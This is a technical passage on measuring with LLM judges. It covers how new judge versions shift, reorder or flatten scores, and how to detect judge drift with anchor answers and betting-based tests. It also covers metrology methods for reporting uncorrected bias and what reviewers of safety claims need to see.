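All five changes were larger than chance would produce. Sonnet became more generous and then much stricter, so the first change did not predict the second. A school that graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6 would see scores fall by 133 points even if its pupils wrote equally well in both years.

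### What a new version can change

Zhang and Yang write a judge's score for an item as

score = g(w·z + b)

where z is the judge's list of assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w holds the weight of each criterion, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a number on the scale. A new version can change b, w or g, and each change needs a different response.

| What changes | Effect on the scores | What to do |
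|---|---|---|
| Origin (b) | All items move in the same direction and keep their order | Calibrate: convert the old scores to the new scale |
| Order (w) | Some pairs of items swap places | Rescore the old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution (g) | Different items get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

To find out which changes occur in practice, they had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same 348 research proposals. The proposals came from machine-learning conference submissions whose reviewers had rated soundness and identified flaws. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones. The table gives the shifts in standard deviations of the scores.

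| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank correlation between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Qwen's change was mostly a shift in its origin, and a shift of this size is enough to invalidate a correction. The generous judge from the first section had a bias of 0.8 points, and its verdicts had a standard deviation of 2.0. If a new version were 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, its bias would be 1.4 points. Subtracting the old 0.8 would leave an error of 0.6, more than three times the stated uncertainty of 0.18.

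Gemma's average shift on the other proposals was small enough to be chance, but the order of the proposals changed. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. Someone who checked only the average would conclude that little had changed. Adding any constant to the scores would make the shift worse for at least one group.

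The new Mistral version could no longer separate most of the proposals and gave 93% of them the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound anchors from flawed ones, so only the conversion into a score had failed. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. On 48 pieces of code the same version worked normally, with 31% of scores at the most common value. The failure was therefore specific to this combination of model, prompt and task.

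Zhang and Yang also tested whether the newer versions scored differently because they knew more. Giving both versions the same list of facts about each proposal changed the gap between their scores by only 0.06 standard deviations, about as much as irrelevant facts in the same layout did. But a language model had extracted the facts, which covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so a list written by experts might have a larger effect.

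### Why a single conversion isn't enough

A conversion that uses only the old score can't repair a change of order, because it turns equal old scores into equal new ones. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from the old scores to the new ones, using all 220 proposals in a pool. The conversion reduced the standard deviation of the differences between the two Qwen versions on single proposals from 1.14 points to 1.06. For Gemma, the standard deviation fell from 1.33 to 1.29, so both reductions were less than 8%.

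Part of the remaining spread is noise, which no conversion could remove. When Zhang and Yang scored the proposals a second time, the differences between the Gemma versions largely recurred (a correlation of 0.81), but those between the Qwen versions mostly did not (0.25). This is strong evidence that the new Gemma version disagrees with the old one about particular proposals, but much weaker evidence of such disagreement between the Qwen versions.

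The line was better at correcting the average. It typically removed about 80% of Qwen's average shift when fitted on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals, but it overshot when fitted on 24 of the anchors and left the average slightly further off than before. For Gemma, fitting on the anchors made the error more than ten times larger, because the old version had scored all of them between 6 and 8, which left the slope of the line almost arbitrary. Anchors therefore have to cover the range of scores the judge will give in use.

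### Testing a new version before using it

Zhang and Yang's test for the three kinds of change takes about 200 judge calls. The evaluator runs both versions of the judge on anchors from the same field as the real items, including some known to be good and some known to be flawed.

The evaluator first checks the new judge's resolution. If more than half of its scores are identical, or if its average scores for good and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations, the evaluator should not use the judge.

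The evaluator has to run each version of the judge more than once to check whether both rank the items in the same order, because a judge's ranking varies between runs. If rankings from the two versions agree with each other less than repeated rankings from either version do, the evaluator rescores the old items or keeps the old judge.

If the order is unchanged, only the origin can have shifted. The evaluator then counts the anchors that pass under one version of the judge and fail under the other, and calibrates if they are more than 10% of the anchors.

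Zhang and Yang tried the limits for resolution and origin on two pairs of commercial judges that had played no part in setting them.

| | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on 48 anchors | 0.45 stricter | 0.42 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 3.52 → 3.11 | 1.78 → 2.12 |
| Anchors with a different pass-or-fail result | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Under the rule, both cases required calibration. For the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang checked this on 220 other proposals, where the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of the proposals changed between pass and fail. The shift on the anchors was in the same direction but smaller. Calibrating on the anchors reduced the share of proposals that changed to 19%.

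Zhang and Yang did not use the order check to decide about the GPT pair, which would have failed it. On the anchors, the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated runs of the same version. All three open-weight pairs would also have failed, including Qwen, which they treat mainly as a change of origin. Almost any real change in a judge lowers the correlation slightly, so the check needs a tolerance, but they do not propose one.

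The other limits are also provisional. Zhang and Yang formalised them after seeing most of their results on the open-weight models. The 12.5% for the GPT pair corresponds to six anchors, and with two fewer, the test would have shown no need to calibrate. They recommend repeating a result this close on a larger set. About 24 anchors are enough for a healthy judge if the set includes both good and flawed items. The results also apply to only one kind of text. On code, the Qwen versions showed no detectable shift, so an evaluator has to repeat the test for every task.

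Keeping the old judge isn't always possible either. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4 to the study's account. Sonnet 4 had finished grading the Portuguese essays by then, but it never graded the English ones.

### Whether a newer judge is better

An upgrade that makes the judge more accurate might be worth a new calibration, but not every upgrade does. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on three sets of answer pairs. Of the 18 steps from one judge to the next, only two improved accuracy significantly after correction for multiple tests. Both were upgrades from the smallest Qwen3 model tested (1.7 billion parameters) to the next (4 billion), on two different answer sets. On LLMBar, this upgrade raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No step between MiniMax releases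 changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and the latest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the answers swapped places.

The old correction can fail even when a new judge is as accurate as the old one, because the error rates can change while J stays the same, as they can between two evaluated models. If the example judge's sensitivity and specificity were swapped in a new version, the old correction would estimate the accuracy of a model that is right half the time as 0.17.

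The same caution applies to judges trained specifically for grading. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They trained some on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Every judge trained on the weaker models' mathematics answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points.

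The retrained judges were also nearly as good as the old ones on the weaker models' answers, and some were better. Singh and colleagues conclude that the retrained judges can replace the old ones with little loss. That is true of accuracy, but they did not compare the judges' separate error rates, which a correction depends on.

A new version may also rank items differently because it judges better. Among the six open-weight judges that Zhang and Yang tested, Gemma 4 had the highest correlation with the reviewers' soundness ratings, at 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Its ranking differed substantially from Gemma 3's, but if the goal is to agree with expert reviewers, rescoring the old proposals with Gemma 4 is better than keeping Gemma 3.

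### Telling a changed judge from a worse product

These tests assume that the evaluator knows the judge has changed. A company that uses a judge to monitor a product may only see the average score fall, which could mean that the product has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a set of anchor answers that people have already graded. The current judge regrades one anchor after every few new items. Because the anchor answers and their human grades are fixed, any change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge, not the product.

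An evaluator who wants to raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough has to check after every anchor. Repeating an ordinary significance test this often raises too many false alarms. When nothing has changed, a z-test at the 5% level raises a false alarm once in 20 tests on average, and 27 independent tests would raise at least one 75% of the time. Li ran a z-test on a moving window of recent anchors after every new grade, which Li describes as standard industry practice. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

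Li uses a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the gap has fallen below its usual value. After each anchor,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + stake × (usual gap − latest gap)]

The gambler chooses each stake from past results only. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the wealth doesn't grow on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the gambler plays and however often anyone looks. Li places ten bets, one on a fall and one on a rise for each of five grading criteria. With an alarm at a wealth of 100, the chance of a false alarm from any of them is at most 10%.

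Suppose the judge becomes stricter by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li's formula halves the gaps to fit the betting range, so the difference in the bracket is 0.075. With a stake of 1, the wealth grows by about 7.5% per anchor and reaches 100 after 64 anchors. If the judge regrades one anchor for every five new items, reaching 100 takes 320 new items. Real gaps vary, so the growth is slower and less regular.

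A separate alarm monitors the product's own scores. An anchor alarm is attributed to a change in the judge unless the product alarm went off more than a set number of items earlier. The rule allows a gap between the alarms because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the product alarm first.

Li tested the method in simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the change came after item 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge without notice and graded more leniently, by up to 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. In the other, the judge stayed the same but received a stricter prompt. Li used 200 anchors, regraded one for every five items, and set the waiting period for the strict-prompt test to 300 items.

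| | Chat answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model detected as a judge change | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Strict prompt correctly attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms without any change, betting method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms without any change, repeated z-test | 75% | 67% |

(Li's abstract gives 240 of 240 for the summaries, but the results table has 120 runs.)

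The 60 detections probably include two false alarms from before the change, since Li's comparison of methods gives 97% for the same test. Li's method never mistook the change to a more lenient model for a change in the product, but this was partly guaranteed, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores. The strict prompt is the harder test. The product had also become worse in half of its 120 runs, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs. A team that got this verdict would still have to recalibrate the judge before it could see the product's decline.

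The anchors must also be regraded often enough. With 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. In the recommended set-up, monitoring costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge grade everything, and the anchors account for 20 of those percentage points.

The bets follow the average gap, so they could miss a change like Gemma's, where the new version was stricter on weak items and more lenient on strong ones. Separate bets for weak and strong anchors would detect it, but they need twice as many bets, a higher alarm limit and more anchors. If human standards change, the gap to the old human grades no longer measures the judge's error, and Li recommends having people grade the anchors again.

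### A judge that stayed within the human range

Regular checks don't always find a problem. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Netflix that assesses whether short explanations of why a title was recommended are fit to show. During a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members, the judge assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Each week, at least three people graded each explanation in a fresh sample of about 300, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

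Kong and colleagues compared the judge and each rater with the majority. They would raise an alert if the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, such as the share of bad explanations rejected. The judge never scored that low in any week, even on newly added titles, so its instructions never had to be revised.

The range changes with the difficulty of the sample. If three raters reject 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations, the average is 90%, the standard deviation is 5 points and the judge has to reject at least 80%. If they reject 95%, 85% and 75%, the limit drops to 65%. A judge that fell from 85% to 70% would trigger an alert in the first case but not in the second. However, the standard is harder for the judge than for the raters, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority and the judge's doesn't.

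Staying in this range shows that the judge is about as reliable as a human rater. That is the right standard for a filter, but it isn't strict enough for a corrected score. If the example judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.65, the judge may still be within the human range, but the old correction overstates the score of a model that is right half the time by 4 points. The experiment was also short, and Kong and colleagues don't report any change of judge model during it, so it provides little evidence about how a judge performs after a new release.

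The weekly grading was useful even without an alert. The raters found explanations that met every required criterion but were still confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared a genre but came from very different cultures. These problems might not have changed the agreement figures, so the experts updated the grading guidelines when a pattern recurred.

### When to recalibrate

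An evaluator should recalibrate when the provider announces a new version, the anchor scores trigger an alarm, or the prompt changes. Using a dated version, if the provider offers one, avoids most unannounced changes. An evaluator who uses a model name that always points to the latest release needs to rescore the anchors on a schedule.

Recalibrating for a new judge usually takes much less work than calibrating for a new evaluated model, because the human labels describe the answers and stay valid. The evaluator runs the new judge on the existing calibration set and recalculates its error rates. In the worked example, this takes 200 judge calls and no new human grading. The calibration answers must still resemble the answers being graded now, and they should be unfamiliar to the new judge, which public material may not be. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals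 they checked, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5.

The number of anchors needed to detect a shift depends on how much the two versions differ from item to item. For a test at the 5% level that finds a real shift 80% of the time, it is roughly

m = 8·(d/Δ)²

where Δ is the smallest shift that matters and d is the standard deviation of the differences between the versions' scores for the same item. In Sunkavalli's data, d was between 47 and 104 points. If d is 50, then 20 essays can detect a shift of 32 points and 100 essays a shift of 14. This fits Sunkavalli's own simulations, in which 20 essays were enough for four of the five version changes and the 19-point change for Opus needed about 100.

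Tracking the judge's agreement with human graders also revealed changes, but less efficiently. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point change for Sonnet in 77% of simulations, and it didn't show whether the new version was stricter or more lenient.

Before recalibrating, the evaluator should check that their software still reads the judge's verdicts correctly. In an experiment on debate between judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the software counted any unreadable initial verdict as a vote for the first answer, without recording that it had done so. Debate appeared to raise accuracy by up to 32 points, but nobody can tell how much of that gain came from unreadable verdicts. If a new release formatted its verdicts in a way the software couldn't read, the same rule would produce what looked like a sudden position bias.

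Recalibration corrects average scores better than individual ones. Sunkavalli used 100 human-graded essays to estimate each judge version's average error and subtracted it. This removed the false 133-point decline between Sonnet versions, leaving an error of about 13 points in either direction. For single essays, the typical error across the judges fell only from 191 to 160 points. With a pass mark of 600, the original Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

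## Reporting a bias that cannot be corrected

Subtracting an estimated bias helps only if the estimate holds for the answers the judge is grading now. When it may not hold, metrologists leave the reading uncorrected, state the bias, and widen the uncertainty interval around the reading.

### When to leave a bias in the score

*Treatment of uncorrected bias*, a page in the online statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons for not correcting a bias. First, the correction may cost more than it is worth, for example if it means changing software or adjusting every reading by hand. Second, a laboratory may have documented a bias without understanding its cause, or may find that it doesn't repeat reliably. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997)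 adds a third, that the user may be unable to alter the instrument. Its example is an automated device that drifts with temperature, has no temperature sensor and runs on software that the user can't change.

A judge's bias can't always be corrected. Someone who reads a benchmark score in a company's report usually has neither the answers nor the individual verdicts, so they can't rerun the judge with the answers swapped. An evaluator who has both may find that the judge's bias varies between tasks for no apparent reason, and Eurachem's procedure advises against correcting a bias of unknown cause.

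Phillips and colleagues still strongly recommend correcting whenever it is practical. Their method is for the cases that remain.

### The interval around an uncorrected score

For a reading y with an estimated bias d, the true value lies between

y − (U + d) and y + (U − d)

d is positive when the reading is too high. U is the expanded uncertainty, which is twice the combined standard uncertainty for an interval of about 95%. The evaluator calculates U as if they were going to correct the bias, so U includes the uncertainty of d. If either bracket is negative, the evaluator sets it to zero.

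That last condition keeps the reading inside the interval, which would otherwise be the same as the one around the corrected score. Phillips and colleagues added the condition because a negative uncertainty would confuse people who use the result.

Suppose a judge marks 60% of 1,000 answers as correct. On several other tasks with human labels, its score was too high by between 0.02 and 0.12, for unknown reasons. If every value in that range is equally likely, the best estimate of the bias is the midpoint, d = 0.07. The standard uncertainty of d is half the width of the range divided by √3, or 0.05/√3 = 0.029. The standard uncertainty from sampling is 0.016. The combined uncertainty is √(0.029² + 0.016²) = 0.033, and doubling this gives U = 0.066. The lower limit is 0.60 − (0.066 + 0.07) = 0.46. Because d is larger than U, the upper limit is the raw score of 0.60.

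The corrected score would be 0.53, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.60, so the two ways of reporting agree almost exactly. Both require estimating the bias, but leaving it in the score means the published number is the one the judge produced, which anyone can check against the verdicts and correct differently later.

The observed range also depends on how many tasks the evaluator tried. If the bias is equally likely to lie anywhere in its true range, the range observed over five tasks covers on average only about two thirds of the true range. Widening the observed range to make up for this gives a standard uncertainty of 0.043 for the bias and an interval from 0.44 to 0.62.

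The rule gives an unnecessarily wide interval when the bias is large. If d were 0.20 with the same U, the interval would run from 0.33 to 0.60, twice as wide as the interval around the corrected score. An evaluator whose judge has a bias that large should correct it or find another judge.

Phillips and colleagues recommend stating the signed bias and the combined standard uncertainty next to the interval, so that others can use them in their own calculations. A reader can't get the interval for three standard uncertainties by scaling the published one for two. In the example, the upper limit for two equals the reading, so scaling would leave it there, but the correct limits for three are 0.43 and 0.63.

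### Why the bias can't be added as a random error

Some laboratories treat a known bias as one more source of random error and add its square to the variances of the others. Phillips and colleagues compared two versions of this with their own rule. One combines the bias with the standard uncertainty in this way and then doubles the result, and the other doubles the standard uncertainty before combining it with the bias. The table applies all three rules to the judge above and gives their coverage, assuming normally distributed errors.

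| Treatment of the bias | Interval | Width | Contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out (sampling error only) | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.06 | 12% |
| Added in squares, then doubled | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.31 | 99.5% |
| Added in squares after doubling | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.19 | 79% |
| Phillips and colleagues' rule | 0.46 to 0.60 | 0.14 | 96% |

Adding squares works for random errors because they are as likely to be positive as negative and partly cancel. This judge's bias is always positive, so half of a symmetric interval lies above 0.60, where the true value almost certainly isn't. The interval in the third row is wider than the one in the last row and still misses the true value five times as often.

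Adding squares is right if the direction of the bias is unknown. If the judge had scored between 0.08 too low and 0.08 too high on other tasks, d would be 0, the standard uncertainty of the bias would be 0.046, and the interval would be 0.50 to 0.70.

### Testing a score against a safety limit

The sign of the bias matters most when a score has to stay under a limit. Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 5% of a model's answers are harmful. A judge flags 3% of 2,000 answers, but on labelled sets it has under-reported harm by between 0 and 2 percentage points. Sampling error alone gives an interval from 2.2% to 3.8%, which supports the claim. With d = −1 point, the interval becomes 2.6% to 5.4%, which no longer supports the claim because it extends above 5%.

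Factories handle this by accepting a part only if its reading falls within a narrower range, which Phillips and colleagues call the conformance zone. Here the upper bracket is about 2.4 points, so the evaluator could accept the claim only if the judge flagged fewer than about 2.6% of the answers. If the judge over-reported harm instead, the developer could pass with a raw rate closer to the limit.

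### Biases that overlap

When a reading has several independent biases, Phillips and colleagues add them with their signs. In their example, a measuring machine has biases of −4.0 and +6.5 micrometres, which add up to +2.5. Their uncertainties, 5.3 and 8.0, don't cancel but combine to 9.6.

Overlapping biases need a further step to avoid counting the overlap twice. Phillips and colleagues attach an accessory to the machine, measure a new bias of −2.0 micrometres, and estimate that 30% to 50% of it is already included in the earlier figure. They subtract the midpoint, 40%, and add only the remaining −1.2 micrometres to the total. They combine the uncertainty of the overlap with the random errors.

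A judge's length and style biases overlap in the same way. Suppose padding the answers raises a model's score by 0.05 and rewriting them as lists raises it by 0.04, but the lists are also longer. If 30% to 50% of the list effect is due to length, the midpoint gives an overlap of 0.016, and the combined bias is 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.016 = 0.074 instead of 0.09. The overlap has a standard uncertainty of 0.002, which hardly matters.

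The 30% to 50% range is hard to defend for a judge, and an evaluator doesn't need it because they can test answers that are both padded and formatted as lists. If these score 0.07 above the original answers, the combined bias is 0.07, however much the two biases overlap.

The bias measured against human labels already includes the effects of length and style, along with everything else that makes the judge differ from people. Adding a separately measured length bias to the 0.07 in the worked example would count length twice. The length bias is still worth reporting separately, because the relative sizes of the biases change when a model starts to write differently.

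### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a formal guarantee instead of an interval. They measure how far irrelevant changes to the answers move a judge's scores, then transform the scores so that such changes can rarely move them by more than a chosen amount. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The guarantee is

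P(distance between M(D) and M(D′) > τ) ≤ δ

D is a fixed set of answers, and D′ is the same set with one answer altered in a way that shouldn't affect its quality. M gives the published scores for a set. The distance is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores, τ is the tolerance, and δ is the highest acceptable probability that the distance exceeds τ.

The evaluator first scores the original set and a number of randomly altered copies, and calculates the typical distance between them, Δ. They then pull every score toward a central value, multiplying its distance from the centre by a factor α, until

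α·Δ·√(2/δ) < τ

Finally, they add random noise, up to a maximum set by the remaining tolerance. Half of δ covers the altered answers and half covers the noise.

With τ = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.2, α must be below 0.18. With α = 0.15 and 500 questions, the standard deviation of the noise can be at most 0.002.

Shrinking the scores reduces the bias and the real differences by the same factor. Suppose two models are 0.20 apart, and 0.10 of that gap is due to formatting. After shrinking with α = 0.15, they are 0.030 apart, and formatting still accounts for half of the gap, 0.015. The noise doesn't help either, since the theorem only limits how much there can be, and the guarantee would hold without any. Shrinking also reduces the spread of the scores whatever its cause, so the smaller spread is not evidence that the bias has been mitigated, though Feuer and colleagues treat it as such.

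The experiments tested four judges (GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The transformed scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, and above 80% for most combinations of judge and bias. The original rankings are the judge's own, so a high correlation shows that the transformation lost little information, not that it brought the scores closer to human opinion. The abstract gives τ as 0.5, but the settings section gives 0.05, which would make the guarantee ten times as strict.

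The two biases tested are formatting and schematic adherence, which comes from *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). Schematic adherence measures how well a judge's scores on separate criteria predict its overall verdict. For the DeepSeek judge, the criteria left more than 90% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained. This is a warning about the judge, but unlike Δ, it doesn't measure how far the scores move when an answer changes. Some of the unexplained variance may also be legitimate judgment that the criteria don't cover.

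The guarantee has several limits, most of which Feuer and colleagues state. It applies to one fixed set of answers and one way of altering them. It does not cover accuracy, so a judge that scores every answer 0.8 points too high has a Δ of zero. Each altered copy of the set differs from the original in only one answer, whereas a model prone to using lists uses them in most of its answers.

The guarantee covers an untested bias only if its effect is no larger than the largest one measured, which the evaluator can't know without testing it. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety comparisons, an evaluator who had tested length but not apologies would have set the bound far too low. The guarantee may not cover even all the measured biases in the published experiments, because Feuer and colleagues combined the sizes of the biases as a root mean square, which is smaller than the largest of them.

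Researchers also keep finding new biases. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that an answer encouraging a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin broke a rule against regulated advice, but it found no violation when it checked the same answer against the whole OpenAI Model Spec, which contains that rule. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested, and asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably help. A correction calibrated one rule at a time would therefore miss harm when a judge checks all the rules at once.

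Measuring Δ is useful even without the shrinking and the noise. An evaluator can reformat a model's answers, see how far and in which direction the model's average score moves, and report that shift as a bias with an interval.

### Official and company guidance

In January 2026, NIST published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, for public comment until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's practices are voluntary, and one of its three sections covers analysing and reporting results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft and has more detail on judges. It advises evaluators to validate a judge against human judgments on a representative sample, check it for bias and calibration,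 keep its logs, record the model version, provider, prompts and settings, and report uncertainty. It mentions prediction-powered inference as an option.

This covers much of what a reviewer needs but leaves gaps. The International Network doesn't explain how to report a bias that remains after the check, so an evaluator could follow its advice on uncertainty by reporting the interval from 0.57 to 0.63 above. Its advice to use the same graders for every model is sound but doesn't make the scores comparable if the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between models. The document is also about capability evaluations, so it leaves out safeguard testing, including tests of refusals, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which many safety claims rely on.

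NIST's second 2026 document, AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses statistical models of benchmark scores to separate the sources of variation in a score and to estimate how difficult each question is. It demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, all of which have fixed answers. The resulting intervals are often more precise than the usual ones, but they describe variation between questions and runs, so an evaluator who uses a judge has to add the judge's bias separately.

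Google's October 2026 guidance is specifically about judges. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that the guidance has three parts: repeating each judgment to see whether the scores are stable, comparing the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and using several judges.

Repeated judgments reveal random error only. Norman and colleagues' most position-biased judge was also almost perfectly repeatable.

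The advice on chance is good. If 90% of the test answers are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time and has a Cohen's kappa of 0. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, another Google source, recommends kappa for the same reason. But kappa doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. On a model that is right half the time, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a kappa of 0.6, and so does a judge with the two figures swapped. The first gives the model a score of 0.60 and the second gives it 0.40, so a report needs both error rates.

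Google gives two reasons for using several judges. First, each judge can score a single criterion, so that good formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* supports this concern, since scores on different criteria in Arena-Hard-Auto had correlations above 0.93. Second, agreement between at least two models can be treated as a sign that scoring is still working, without immediate human review. This check fails when the judges share their errors, as did the nine judges that were equivalent to about two independent ones. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

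*Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, describes a test of whether language models steer home buyers by race. One serious risk was that the provider would withdraw the judge model and break the evaluation, so the organisations ask for documented procedures for replacing a judge. Their manual checks of the raw data also found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

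### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who relies on a judge's score for a safety claim must be able to redo the correction and see where nobody has tested it. The table lists the minimum to report.

| Item | What to include | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Dated version, provider, settings, full prompt and every rule in it | Whether the calibration used the same instrument |
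| Raw score | Number of answers, both answer orders if pairwise, treatment of ties and unreadable verdicts | Whether the software created part of the effect |
| Corrected score | Formula, both error rates and the interval | Whether the correction is larger than its uncertainty |
| Calibration data | Number of labels of each kind, which models wrote the answers, how often the human graders agreed | Whether the rare kind of answer has enough labels |
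| Remaining bias | Sign, range, the tasks that gave the range, and any overlap | Whether the claim survives at the unfavourable end |
| Conditions tested | Tasks, evaluated models, answer lengths and formats, date of the last anchor check | Whether the claim goes beyond them |
| Use of the judge in development | Any training, selection or prompt tuning with its scores | Whether the calibration came before or after |
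| Biases tested | The list of tests, including those that found nothing | Which known biases nobody looked for |

For the judge in the worked example, the entry on remaining bias could read: "The raw score is 0.60 on 1,000 answers. The bias is +0.07, with a range of +0.02 to +0.12 on five tasks, and its cause is unknown. The combined standard uncertainty is 0.033. The interval is 0.46 to 0.60, not widened for the small number of tasks."

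The report should come with the judge's verdicts and, if privacy allows, the human labels. A reviewer can then rerun the judge on the calibration set or grade a random sample of the answers by hand. Grading 100 answers gives a standard error of about 5 points for a model that is right half the time, which is enough to notice a bias of 15 points. For a claim about rare harm, the reviewer should label answers the judge passed as harmless, because any harm it missed is among them. If 300 randomly chosen passed answers contain no harmful ones, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed answers are harmful.
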